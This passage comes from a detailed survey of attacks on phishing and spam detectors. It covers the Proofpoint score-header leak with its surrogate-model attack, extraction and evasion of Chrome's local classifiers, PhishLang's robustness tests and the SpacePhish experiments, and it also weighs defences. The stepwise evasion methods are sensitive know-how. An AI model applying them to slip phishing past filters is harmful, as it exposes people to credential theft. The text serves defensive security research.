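Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten existing phishing detectors on a wider range of material. They scored each one with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written than on human-written content. SecureNet, the best of them on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues caution that the two kinds of content came from different collections, so machine authorship may not have caused the drop.

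The tests on rewritten emails come closest to an evasion attack, because a language model rephrases phishing content to make it harder to detect while keeping its purpose. The results depended on the rewriting procedure. SecureNet scored 0.74 on emails rewritten with one procedure and 0.46 on emails rewritten with another. For ScamLLM, another academic detector, the scores were 0.57 and 0.01. A detector's score on one kind of machine-written phishing is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another.

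Chen and colleagues also took phishing messages that SecureNet had recognised and compared those that a commercial detector, PhishingV3, missed with those it caught. Across five language models, expressions of urgency were 23 to 41 percentage points rarer in the missed messages, and requests to log in or check an account were 17 to 34 points rarer. A conversational tone made no significant difference. PhishingV3 thus seems to rely on telltale phrases, much as the filters of 2004 relied on telltale words. Because the comparison is between different messages, it can't prove that removing the urgency from a given message would get it past the detector. It does suggest that phishers who can make a request calmly have less need of good words.

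## Scores leaked in email headers: Proofpoint, 2019

In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, of the firm Silent Break Security, found that Proofpoint, which sells email security to organisations, wrote its filter's scores into the headers of the messages it checked. Headers are the technical lines of an email, which mail programs usually hide. A spammer can learn far more from these scores than from a simple pass or fail. One who learns only whether each test message got through may need thousands of them to compile a good word list.

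In *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September, Landers and Pearce (2019) discussed how machine learning could be used by "red teams", who attack organisations, with their permission, to find weaknesses. They also released code for the attack on Proofpoint. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes it as a way to steal scored emails and build a copycat model from them.

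### From headers to a copy of the filter

According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, they noticed the scores, then sent many emails through the filter and collected the headers. Each header held several scores, and they looked at how these correlated with one another. They chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it was related to the spam and phishing scores and to the score of the core engine, MLX. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with a higher number meaning a safer email, the reverse of the scores described so far.

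They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. With this surrogate model, they could test as many words as they liked without sending any mail. Words such as "asset" and "calculation" improved the predicted score, while "software" and "unsub" made it worse. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave these emails better scores.

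In a later reply, Proofpoint explained how a sender outside the organisation could read the headers. The sender writes to an address that doesn't exist. Proofpoint's filter scores the message and passes it to the customer's own mail server, which finds no such mailbox and returns a "bounce" message containing the scored headers. Email that the filter blocks never reaches that server, so this route presumably reveals scores only for email the filter lets through.

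Pearce and Landers needed no knowledge of the model's design or training data, so their attack was black-box. They collected scores from Proofpoint's live system but searched for words offline, where Proofpoint could not see what they were doing. MITRE describes a similar leak at Cylance, a maker of antivirus software, also in 2019. Researchers at Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging in Cylance's malware detector and used the scores in the logs to work out which properties made a file look trustworthy. They then got malicious files past the detector by adding those properties.

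### Why a score reveals more than a decision

Suppose a filter adds up word weights and flags any message that scores above 2. An attacker who knows none of the weights sends a spam message once unchanged and three times with one extra word.

| Test message | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original spam | 3.4 | Spam |
| With "timetable" added | 2.9 | Spam |
| With "minutes" added | 3.1 | Spam |
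| With "bargain" added | 4.2 | Spam |

*An invented example.*

Subtracting the first score from the second gives the weight of "timetable", 2.9 − 3.4 = −0.5. The same method gives "minutes" a weight of −0.3 and "bargain" +0.8. The attacker can then calculate that three words with the same weight as "timetable" would lower the message's score to 1.9 and get it delivered. An attacker who saw only the decisions would have learned nothing about the three words.

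An attacker who sees the scores can test many words in the same message. With 1,000 words, there are 1,001 unknowns, the weight of each word and the filter's constant, and each scored message gives one equation. So 1,001 suitably varied messages are enough to recover every weight. With a list of the same length but only yes-or-no answers, Lowd and Meek's attacker typically needed about 25,000 queries to get a single message past naive Bayes.

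A single score with 999 possible values can carry almost as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The score is also useful even when the message is far from the threshold, so the attacker can skip Lowd and Meek's first step of constructing a message close to it.

Unlike the filter in this example, real filters may round their scores, which hides small weights, and may give a word a different effect in different messages. They also use evidence from outside the text. When a word's effect varies, subtracting two scores gives its effect in only one message, but a surrogate trained on many scored messages can estimate its typical effect. A surrogate that uses only words can't reproduce the influence of evidence such as the sender's reputation, but it can still be a good guide to wording if that influence isn't closely tied to particular words in the collected emails.

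### The public record

On 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk, MITRE assigned the weakness the number CVE-2019-20634. MITRE is the American non-profit that leads Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public system for numbering security flaws in products. *CVE-2019-20634* describes how an attacker can collect scores from headers, build a copycat model and use it to write emails that score better, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

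The entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does. An attacker can exploit this flaw over the internet without an account or any help from a user, but the attack is complex. The only damage counted is a small loss of confidentiality. The entry records no loss of integrity, which covers unauthorised changes to data or to what a system does.

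The 3.7 score covers only the leak of information about the filter, not any harm from malicious emails that get through as a result. If the assessor had also counted a small loss of integrity, the same formula would have given 4.8, which is medium. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 4.3, also medium, under the older CVSS 2 formula.

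### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the flaw affects every version of its Email Protection product but argues that it does little damage. The spam engine, MLX, commonly works alongside a newer engine called the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updates its scoring model in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint therefore believes the newer engine cannot be copied from a batch of collected scores. It adds that MLX scores are used only to detect spam, not viruses or other malware, and that the researchers copied an interim score that the product does not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint's other products, including Targeted Attack Protection, are unaffected.

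According to Proofpoint, the attack works only under three assumptions, each of which it disputes:

| The attack assumes that | Proofpoint's answer |
|---|---|
| Proofpoint does not actively update its spam rules | It updates them every five minutes |
| The customer's mail servers send bounce messages for addresses that don't exist | Its recommended settings prevent this |
| MLX is the customer's only spam detection | The "vast majority" of customers also use the newer engine |

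Proofpoint advised customers to make sure their system's configuration had been checked recently, a service it offered free, and to turn on a feature called Recipient Verification. This feature stops messages to invalid addresses before they reach the customer's own servers, so those servers send no bounces containing scores. Customers could also stop the filter from adding X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details, the header containing the scores, to any message. Proofpoint said that removing the header would not make the filter less effective, because customers mainly use the header to see the scores in other systems.

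The optional step, which stops the filter from writing scores in headers, is the more thorough of the two. Recipient Verification prevents attackers from collecting scores through bounce messages, but anyone with a mailbox at a customer's organisation, including an intruder who has taken one over, could still read them in the headers of delivered mail. Without the scores, an attacker inside or outside the organisation would have to rely on yes-or-no answers.

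### What the attack achieved

There is good evidence that the scores leaked and that outsiders could use them. Proofpoint's own severity rating marks the report as confirmed, working attack code as available, and the remedy as temporary. MITRE also records that the live product gave the rewritten emails better scores, which is stronger evidence than success against a surrogate model alone.

It is less clear how many malicious emails reached an inbox. MITRE concludes that the researchers bypassed the filter, but the step it describes is an improvement in scores, and an email can score better and still be blocked by MLX or another layer. MITRE doesn't report how many emails the researchers sent, how closely the surrogate matched the original or what share of previously blocked emails then got through.

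Proofpoint's argument about the newer engine is plausible, because scores returned from addresses that don't exist should reveal little about a model adapted to a particular person's mail. But Proofpoint published no test of this, and the argument doesn't apply to the minority of customers who relied on MLX alone.

Its other objections are weaker. An interim score that doesn't block spam directly may still contribute to the score that does, so improving it could help the attacker. Frequent rule updates would defeat an old surrogate only if they changed the weights of the words it had identified, and Proofpoint doesn't say how much those weights changed. A rule written against one new spam campaign might leave most of them unchanged. While the leak stayed open, an attacker could also collect fresh scores and retrain the surrogate.

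Neither MITRE nor Proofpoint reports a direct test. Such a test would compare how many matched emails, with and without the surrogate's suggested words, reached real mailboxes protected by both engines.

By 2026 Proofpoint was disclosing less about its models. According to its model card, a short public description of an AI system, its detectors combine message content with links, sender reputation and other signals (Proofpoint, 2026). The company retrains them using feedback from live operation and withholds its training methods to protect them. Before deploying a new model, it tests the model on labelled data and runs it on live traffic alongside the existing one. These tests show how well a model handles ordinary mail and known attacks, but the card describes no test against an attacker who builds a surrogate model and adapts to it.

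### An ordinary number for a learned model

A filter can receive a CVE number even if it does exactly what its programmers intended. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes the CVE programme's rules, which deliberately avoid a strict definition of a vulnerability. Something counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. The organisations that assign numbers may also accept any new report of a flaw with a negative impact.

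A CVE number has practical consequences because, as Spring and colleagues explain, security teams organise much of their work around these numbers. When US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which includes only flaws with a CVE number. Commercial scanners identify the version of a program and look up the CVE numbers that apply to it. In the 2019 case, researchers, customers and Proofpoint could use the number as a common name for the problem, and the company published a reply with mitigations.

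The usual remedy, installing a corrected version, doesn't fit this case well. MITRE's entry covers the product up to 8 September 2019, but that is the day after the talk, and Proofpoint lists all versions as affected without naming a corrected one. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact. Removing the header comes close to a fix for the leak, but it only mitigates the deeper problem that some words make the model score any spam as more legitimate.

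Eleven days before the CVE entry appeared, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, had published a vulnerability note on the underlying problem. The note covered all neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence a network's input can make it misclassify. It knew of no specific practical solution, and it notified no vendors because the note concerned no particular product. It recommended training and testing models on deliberately altered examples and surrounding them with other defences. The note was so broad that it gave companies little to act on, whereas the Proofpoint CVE entry identified a header that customers could switch off.

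The categories for ordinary software flaws also fit this case poorly. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the National Vulnerability Database, classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which covers programs that compare two things wrongly. The filter had not done this, and a category for exposed information would have suited the leak better. Proofpoint's *Security Advisories* page labels the case a "Security Notice" but labels two other flaws "Security Advisory". The page also lists the case as CVE-2019-20364, with two digits transposed, so a customer who searches it for the correct number will not find the entry.

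### Vulnerability or incident

Databases of AI failures generally treat the case as a demonstration. MITRE's ATLAS labels it an "Exercise" rather than an "Incident". The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) lists it as a deployment-stage security risk under "Adversarial Example", a label that describes the rewritten emails but not the leaked scores or the copied model.

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists Pearce and Landers' description of their code as a report without an incident number. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the database records an incident only if there is an alleged harm or near harm, and they introduced a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The current rules, in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for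 the AI Incident Database* (2026), normally exclude proof-of-concept attacks from the incidents unless they harm somebody or nearly do. By that standard the Proofpoint case is an issue, since the public record identifies no victim. A criminal who used the same method quietly would leave little trace in such a database, because the recipient of a malicious email usually can't tell how its author chose the words.

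## A phishing detector shipped inside the browser: Google Chrome

Google installs Chrome's phishing detector on every user's computer, which gives everyone, including phishers, white-box access to it. An attacker can extract the model, read its weights and test any number of pages on it without contacting Google. To study Proofpoint's filter, by contrast, Pearce and Landers had to collect its scores and train an imitation.

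### Why Google runs a detector there anyway

Chrome checks addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's list of known dangerous sites, but the list can't include a page Google has not yet examined. Until 2024, Chrome updated its local copy of the list every 30 to 60 minutes, while most dangerous sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, a site that reposts technology news. A detector in the browser can classify a new page as soon as it loads. It also examines the page the user sees, even if the site shows Google's crawlers something harmless.

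Privacy is another reason to analyse pages on the user's own computer. According to Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021), Chrome by default never sends images of pages outside the browser. At that time, Chrome counted the colours on a page and compared the result with stored colour profiles. An update in July 2021 cut the average wait for a result from 1.8 seconds to 100 milliseconds, and the share of checks that took more than five seconds from 16.25% to under 1.6%. Speed matters because a warning comes too late for someone who has already typed in a password.

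### Recovering the hidden rules, 2016

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered the phishing detector in Chrome, which then had more than a billion users. They worked on Chromium, the open-source version of the browser. They used a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs, to find the function that scores each page and copy the model out of the computer's memory.

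The model was a logistic regression, like Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, but with 2,130 rules in place of single words. Each rule after the first combined one to four features of the page's address, structure or text:

log-odds = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × (Vᵢ,₁ × Vᵢ,₂ × …), summed over rules 2 to 2,130

score = e^(log-odds) / (1 + e^(log-odds))

Here Wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and each V is the value of one of its features, from 0 (absent) to 1. Because the rule multiplies its features, it has no effect unless all of them are present. For example, one two-feature rule had a weight of −1.27, so fully matching it lowered a page's log-odds by 1.27. The second formula converts the log-odds into a score between 0 and 1. Log-odds of zero give a score of 0.5, which was the threshold.

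Google had tried to hide the model's features by storing each one as a *hash*, a fixed-length code that a standard function computes from text and that is impractical to reverse. Chrome hashed the features of each page and looked for matches in the model. An attacker can do the same with guesses, because Google could not keep the hashing method secret when the browser had to run it. Hashing gives little protection to common words, which are much easier to guess than a long random password. Liang and colleagues hashed parts of known web addresses, phrases from ordinary text in seven languages, and short combinations of letters. The ordinary text alone revealed 292 of the model's 432 words and phrases in under nine hours. In all, they recovered 815 of the 1,009 features.

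With these features, Liang and colleagues could read 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) completely and another 196 in part. They then took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public database, and either added features typical of legitimate pages or removed features typical of phishing. Each method alone got all 100 pages past the detector in the latest version of Chrome. When they added only words and phrases, they needed an average of 3.7 per page. Removing features took more care because the same feature could appear both in rules that raised the score and in rules that lowered it, but no page needed more than five removals.

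One page imitating Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986, or log-odds of about 6.57. Adding six terms lowered the score to 0.2784, or log-odds of −0.95, so each term lowered the log-odds by about 1.25 on average. This was a good word attack, but the attacker could calculate which words to add without sending test messages. The attack is also easier on a web page than in an email sales pitch, because the added words can match the background colour and stay invisible to the victim.

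If a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome sent its address to Google's servers, which could analyse the page more thoroughly and made the final decision on whether to block it. Chrome sent nothing for pages that scored lower, so an attacker who fooled the weaker detector on the user's computer also avoided the stronger ones on the servers.

Liang and colleagues found no complete remedy. Longer phrases would be harder to guess letter by letter, but an attacker could still take candidate phrases from real web pages. Closed-source or deliberately confusing code would slow the analysis but not prevent it. Retraining, the defence that worked for Lowd and Meek, helps less here because Chrome delivers each new model to the attacker's computer too.

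### Attacks with less knowledge, 2021

In a 2021 paper in the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems*, researchers attacked the same filter with full, partial and no knowledge of the model. When they had full or partial knowledge, they also recovered features by hashing guesses. Their programs altered known phishing pages step by step without changing how the pages looked or worked. They reported a 100% success rate against Google's filter, with each website taking less than a second.

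They also tried their altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security company Bitdefender. The most successful attack got 81% of the pages through, but a phisher could not count on that rate. The result suggests that the two companies' detectors relied on similar evidence, and that an attacker can use Chrome's detector as a ready-made surrogate for one that is harder to inspect.

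### The image classifier, 2023

Google's main change to the local detector, made by 2023, was to add a second model, a neural network that judges each page by its appearance. According to a report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, a model update in March 2022 let Chrome identify 2.5 times as many suspect sites as before. But when Miao, Feng and colleagues examined the new system in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Chrome still used the older feature-based model, and the 2016 technique still fooled it.

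The image classifier takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 × 48 pixels and then enlarges it to the network's input size. The network outputs one score for "harmless" and 18 for different types of phishing, each with its own threshold. Google has not published the types, but Miao and colleagues infer from the results that they correspond to frequently imitated companies, such as Microsoft and Netflix.

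Google had compressed this model to run on ordinary computers and phones. The compressed version could classify a page but could not calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores, which the attack required. After extracting the model, Miao and colleagues therefore rebuilt it in a form that could do this calculation. The rebuilt and original models both correctly classified all 20 test pages, half of which were phishing.

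The attack then had three stages:

1. Alter the small screenshot. A program chose pixels that had a strong influence on the classification but were unlikely to attract a person's attention, and changed them little by little until every phishing score fell below its threshold.
2. Find a full-size image that shrinks to the altered screenshot. On a standard 1920 × 1080 screen, each small pixel summarises about 900 real ones, so many full-size images would do. The program looked for one in which the changes were faint and evenly spread.
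3. Put the changes into a working web page, so that the victim could still type and click.

The first stage produces only an input for the model, as most attacks on image classifiers do. The other two stages turn that input back into a real page, which solves the inverse feature-mapping problem that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had detected, and all 135 passed after alteration. For 20 pages, they also had to fool the feature-based model, which they did with hidden words, as in 2016. Preparing the image for one page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, and the slowest page took almost 88 minutes. A phisher would have to do this only once for each page design. The tests used a modified copy of Chromium and a private server, so the results cover only the local classifiers,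 not Google's blocklist or server-side analysis.

Miao and colleagues tested whether people noticed the alterations by showing 23 computer science students pages for five seconds each and asking them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly identified an alteration in 34.0% of the responses to altered pages, and wrongly reported one in 33.1% of the responses to original pages. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a student who noticed that an altered page was odd but pointed to the wrong place was counted as having missed the alteration. The students were also looking for anything abnormal, which people seldom do when they log in to Netflix.

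Two simple defences worked well against the same attack. Miao and colleagues retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, after which it detected all of the other 85. Smoothing each screenshot before classification, which blurs small changes, restored detection for 92 of the 135 pages (68%). Miao and colleagues did not report how many harmless pages either version flagged, or test either defence against an attacker who adapts to it. An attacker with a copy of the retrained or smoothed version could run the same search against it. They expect new attacks to get around current defences and recommend regular retraining.

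### What protects Chrome users in 2026

Google has since strengthened the checks around these classifiers. In 2024 Chrome's default Standard mode began checking addresses against Google's server-side list in real time, using a method that Google says hides which sites the user visits. An optional Enhanced mode sends Google more data, and Google says it protects users twice as well as Standard mode against phishing and other scams. In Enhanced mode Chrome also runs Gemini Nano, a small language model, on the user's device to recognise scams, according to heise online's *Fraud protection*.

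A real-time list still contains only addresses Google already knows to be dangerous. To measure protection against new pages, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, in *PhishLang* (2026), built 500 imitation phishing sites that could not collect data and tested several security tools on them as soon as they went online. One hundred were ordinary phishing pages. The other 400 used four kinds of disguise: scripts that change how the page behaves, invisible elements that capture the user's clicks (*clickjacking*), changes to the page's structure, and unusual text encoding.

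| Pages (100 of each kind) | Chrome's local detector alone | Safe Browsing, Enhanced mode | PhishLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Behaviour-changing scripts | 5 | 53 | 97 |
| Clickjacking | 11 | 39 | 94 |
| Changed page structure | 9 | 44 | 87 |
| Unusual text encoding | 9 | 29 | 85 |

*Pages detected on the first visit, from Saha Roy and Nilizadeh.*

The published overall detection rate for Chrome's local detector is 15.4%, although the counts in the table give 14.4%. Both figures are close to the 14% that a 2024 study had measured. Enhanced mode detected 44.2%. Safe Browsing's detection rate kept rising after the first visit and reached 67.2% within seven days, but by then many victims of a real campaign would already have given away their passwords. Real phishing pages also circulate in emails and on social media, so Google has more chances to find them than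 it had with these 500 pages.

Given these figures, most phishers would gain little even from attacks with the perfect success rates of 2016 and 2023. If the local detector catches 15 of 100 new phishing pages, a perfect evasion attack raises the number that pass from 85 to 100. A phisher who already uses a common disguise would gain even less.

The local detector still matters for the first people to visit a new page, before any blocklist includes it. Liang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues describe a design in which the detector also determines which pages Google's servers inspect, so a page that evades it may stay off the blocklist for longer. Enhanced mode depends less on the local detector because it gives the servers more information.

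### PhishLang and its robustness tests

PhishLang, the most successful tool in this comparison, also runs entirely on the user's computer. It is a browser extension built around MobileBERT, a small language model. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh trained the model on the source code of web pages, keeping the parts that users read or act on, such as headings, forms, links and scripts, and dropping most of the layout code. On a cheap computer with 2 GB of memory, the model typically took 0.73 seconds to judge a page. PhishLang's results suggest that a detector can be small enough for a browser and still work well.

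The model may raise more false alarms than Chrome could tolerate. The 500-site test did not measure them because it contained no legitimate sites. On an earlier test set, where the legitimate pages came from popular websites, the published accuracy and recall imply that the model flagged about 4% of legitimate pages. It did far better on a live stream of 42.7 million domains, where it flagged 25,796 sites. The researchers checked 2,500 of these by hand and found that 112 were not phishing. At that rate, the model wrongly flagged about three in every 100,000 domains. Ordinary browsing does not closely resemble either collection, so the false-alarm rate for users is uncertain.

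Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested PhishLang's robustness with a published set of 16 changes to a page's code that preserve its appearance and function. One did not apply because it alters a part of the page that the model does not process. In this black-box, problem-space attack, the simulated attacker combined the other 15 changes, could submit up to 35 versions of each page, and saw the model's confidence score each time.

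Under attack, the original model missed 899 of 6,725 phishing pages, or 13%, perhaps including some it would have missed anyway. Scrambling the page's scripts was the most effective change, followed by disguising links to other sites. The researchers then modified PhishLang to ignore elements hidden from the reader, check where forms and links lead, and decode scrambled scripts. They also retrained the model on altered pages. Misses under attack fell to 91, or 1.4%, and ten of the attack's 15 changes no longer caused any.

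Ignoring hidden elements is a better defence against the 2016 attack than learning which hidden words to distrust, because any reassuring text an attacker adds must then be visible to the victim. But the software has to recognise every technique for hiding an element, since an attacker needs only one that it misses.

The repeat test used the same list of changes, so it shows how well the patches work against the attacks they were designed to stop. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh argue that real phishers prefer general tricks that work on many detectors over attacks on a particular model. That is reasonable for a research tool with few users, but a detector with as many users as Chrome's would be a more attractive target. PhishLang's code and model are also public, so an attacker would not need to extract them. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh did not test an attacker who uses the model's weights to calculate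 the most effective changes, as Miao and colleagues did with Google's model.

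## Measuring what a phisher can change: the SpacePhish experiments

Extracting a detector from a browser takes skill and time, and a phisher may not think it worthwhile for a page that will soon be on a blocklist. A page that evades the detector must also persuade somebody to type in a password. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, conclude that most phishers will prefer attacks that take little effort, and that researchers should measure these as well as the most powerful ones. They asked at which points in a detector's processing an attacker can intervene, and how hard each point is to reach.

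### Four places to intervene

The example in SpacePhish is a real phishing page from the PhishTank database. It was hosted on a website-building service, and its address had 52 characters, mostly random letters and digits. Phishing pages often use material from other sites, such as that of the company they imitate, because hosting it themselves would cost more. The detector therefore computes the share of a page's links and images that point to other sites. If the example page had 15 links and images and 12 of them pointed to other sites, the share would be 80%. The detector treats a share below 15% as a sign of a harmless page, and does the same for an address of fewer than 53 characters.

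Apruzzese and colleagues call the page itself the *website space*, which every phisher can modify. The phisher in the example could add 66 hidden links that point to the page's own site. This would lower the external share to 12/81, or 14.8%, without changing what visitors see. The phisher could also replace the address with one from a link-shortening service. Neither change is sure to work, because the phisher doesn't know whether the detector uses these features or how much weight it gives them.

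The *preprocessing space* is the software that turns the page into features. An attacker who can alter this software could make it report an external share of 10% without changing the page. The false values must still be plausible, because the software checks them before passing them on. To alter the software, the attacker would have to break into the device that runs the detector or hide a rule in open-source code that the detector uses.

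In the *machine learning space*, the attacker edits the finished list of features after those checks, just before it reaches the model, so even an address length of zero is possible. This takes deeper access to the same system, and is harder still if the defender has tailored the model to one organisation.

The *output space* contains the verdict, which an intruder could switch from "phishing" to "harmless". Apruzzese and colleagues don't count this as an attack on the model, because it doesn't involve the model's calculation.

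SpacePhish ranks attackers by what they can alter, rather than by what they know, as the familiar scale from black-box to white-box does. It rates changing the page as far easier than tampering with the preprocessing, which is in turn easier than tampering with the finished features.

Apruzzese and colleagues also use the ranking to defend earlier studies that edited features directly. Pierazzi and colleagues object that such edits may match no real item, but Apruzzese and colleagues reply that an attacker with write access to the detector doesn't need one. This is correct, but it does little to justify such studies of phishing. An intruder who controls a victim's computer could disable the detector or record the password, so they would gain nothing from subtly changing the features. Apruzzese and colleagues also consider such an attacker very unlikely in phishing.

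### Why a list of features may match no page

An ordinary phisher can change features only by editing the page, and one edit usually changes several features. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules behind the detector's HTML features, many of which count the same elements. For example, one feature is the proportion of elements that are external, and another records whether external elements outnumber internal ones.

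In the example, both features start at their suspicious values. An attack that changes the feature values directly could switch the external share to "harmless" and leave the other unchanged. No page has that combination, because external elements can't make up less than 15% of the total and also outnumber the internal ones.

A real edit that added 66 links would make both features harmless, because the page would then have 69 internal elements and 12 external ones. But the hidden links in the experiments led nowhere, and a separate feature treats a large number of such links as suspicious, so the edit can also make the page easier to detect.

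Shortening the address has mixed effects too. The shorter length doesn't help, because the original 52 characters already count as short. Removing the hyphens helps, but the new address triggers a feature that looks for well-known shortening services. The page's links to its own site may also start to count as external, because the detector now compares them with the shortening service's domain. A researcher who edits only the feature for address length would miss the other effects.

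### Eighteen detectors and twelve attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues trained detectors on two public collections. δPhish contains 5,511 harmless pages and 1,012 phishing pages, and they drew 2,000 of each from the much larger Zenodo collection. They used logistic regression, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and a convolutional neural network. They built three versions of each, using 35 features of the address, 22 features of the HTML, or all 57. They retrained and tested the resulting 18 detectors, nine per collection, on 50 random splits of the data.

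For each collection, they took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught and attacked them at four levels:

- *Cheap page changes.* The attacker knows only that detectors consider address length and the external share. They shorten the address, and either add 50 hidden links (on δPhish) or rewrite the existing links so that the detector doesn't count them (on Zenodo).
- *Informed page changes.* The attacker also knows the thresholds. In the example, 50 extra links would leave the external share at 12/65, or 18.5%, which is still too high. This attacker would know to add 66.
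- *Preprocessing changes.* The attacker sets features to the values that the researchers expected a real edit to produce.
- *Direct feature changes.* The attacker sets up to 47 of the 57 features to "harmless", whether or not any page could have those values.

At each level, the attacker targeted the address, the HTML or both, which makes 12 attacks, all of them passive. *Multi-SpacePhish*, the extended 2024 version by Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, contains the full results.

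| Collection and model | No attack | Cheap page changes | Informed page changes | Preprocessing changes | Direct feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, logistic regression | 86 | 36 | 63 | 32 | 0 |
| δPhish, random forest | 95 | 77 | 92 | 86 | 0 |
| δPhish, neural network | 95 | 84 | 87 | 82 | 4 |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98 | 32 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97 | 94 | 94 | 21 | 3 |
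| Zenodo, neural network | 97 | 94 | 83 | 99 | 15 |

*Percentage of phishing pages detected by models that use all 57 features, when the attacker targets both address and HTML. Averages over 50 trials, from Yuan and colleagues.*

The low-effort changes take about a dozen lines of simple code, yet they reduced logistic regression's performance by 50 percentage points on one collection and 66 on the other. The other models lost 11 to 18 points on δPhish and only three on Zenodo. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the loss from realistic attacks as 3–10%, which leaves out the worst cases.

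SpacePhish also describes some detectors as immune to the low-effort attacks. Its evidence is the random forest on Zenodo, whose three-point loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), meaning that a difference at least as large would arise by chance 22% of the time if the attack had no effect. But the neural network on Zenodo also lost three points, and its loss was significant (p = 0.002). The forest's results varied much more between trials, with a standard deviation of 17 points compared with the network's six, so the test could not distinguish a small loss from chance. A spread that wide around an average of 94% also means that the forest missed a large share of the pages in at least a few trials. The lack of a significant loss therefore doesn't show that the forest is immune.

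A phisher who guesses what to change can also make a page easier to detect. One random forest that used only address features caught 56% of the original δPhish pages, but 84% after the attacker had shortened the addresses. More knowledge did not always help the attacker either. On δPhish, informed changes got fewer pages past the random forest than guesses did, possibly because adding only the necessary links changed fewer of the other features.

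Detection by the random forest that used only HTML features varied widely with where the attacker intervened. On δPhish, it detected 95% of the pages before any attack. When the attacker targeted the HTML, it detected 84% after low-effort page changes, 80% after informed ones, 55% after preprocessing changes and none after direct feature changes. Testing only direct feature changes would have made the detector look worthless. However, the attacks also differed in how much they changed, because the direct attack reset 20 of the 22 HTML features, while the page attacks relied on a single trick.

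The only defence in these experiments was to leave out features that an attacker might target. A detector that uses only the HTML is largely unaffected by a shortened address, but it has less evidence and is still exposed to changes in the HTML. Leaving out the HTML instead was much worse on δPhish, where the random forest's detection rate for unaltered phishing pages fell from 97% to 45%.

### From 95% to zero

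Yuan and colleagues added 24 new ways to change a page's HTML, six ways to change its address, and 66 combinations of changes, many of which mixed different spaces. Their main new result is that simultaneous changes to the page and in the feature space can lower the detection rate of the HTML-only random forest on δPhish from 95% to zero. One of the combinations that defeated this detector added a long visible text and a large hidden page.

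Adding the text alone, which Yuan and colleagues class as a preprocessing change, left detection at 95%. Adding the hidden page alone lowered it to zero, so the combination was unnecessary. This is more worrying for defenders, because any phisher can add hidden content to their own page without breaking into anything.

The trick's effect depends on the detector's other features and its training data. On δPhish, the hidden page also lowered detection by the random forest with all 57 features from 95% to 4%. On Zenodo, it lowered detection by the HTML-only forest from 90% to 3%, but the forest with all the features still detected 96%. This is probably because the address features were good evidence on Zenodo even before the attack, but poor evidence on δPhish.

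Yuan and colleagues also encoded a page's entire HTML so that the browser had to decode it before showing anything. All three HTML-only detectors then missed every page from Zenodo but caught every page from δPhish. The detectors presumably found almost no elements to count in the encoded pages, and whether such a page looks harmless depends on the examples a detector learned from. A phisher who doesn't know the training data therefore can't tell in advance whether the encoding will help.

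Changes that visitors could easily see, such as new colours, made little difference to most detectors, because the features don't measure them. The most damaging change was invisible to visitors. Ignoring hidden elements, as PhishLang does, could counter both the hidden page and the hidden links.

### An attacker who sees the score

Montaruli and colleagues asked how much better a phisher could do with feedback. In their active, black-box attack, the attacker submits pages and sees the score of each one. They suggest that online scanning services such as VirusTotal could provide this feedback.

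The attack used 16 changes to the HTML, two of them from *SpacePhish*, each designed to preserve the page's look and function. Some add hidden elements to alter the ratios that the detector computes. Others hide suspicious details until the page loads. For example, the source code of a form may list a harmless destination for its data, which a script replaces with the real one in the victim's browser. The detector reads the source code without running scripts, so it misses the real destination.

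The search works in two stages:

1. The attacker tries 11 changes that need to be made only once, such as disguising the form's destination, and keeps each one that lowers the score. This takes 11 queries.
2. The attacker then runs five rounds with the five changes that add elements. In each round, they try all five and keep the one that lowers the score most, if any does. This takes another 25 queries.

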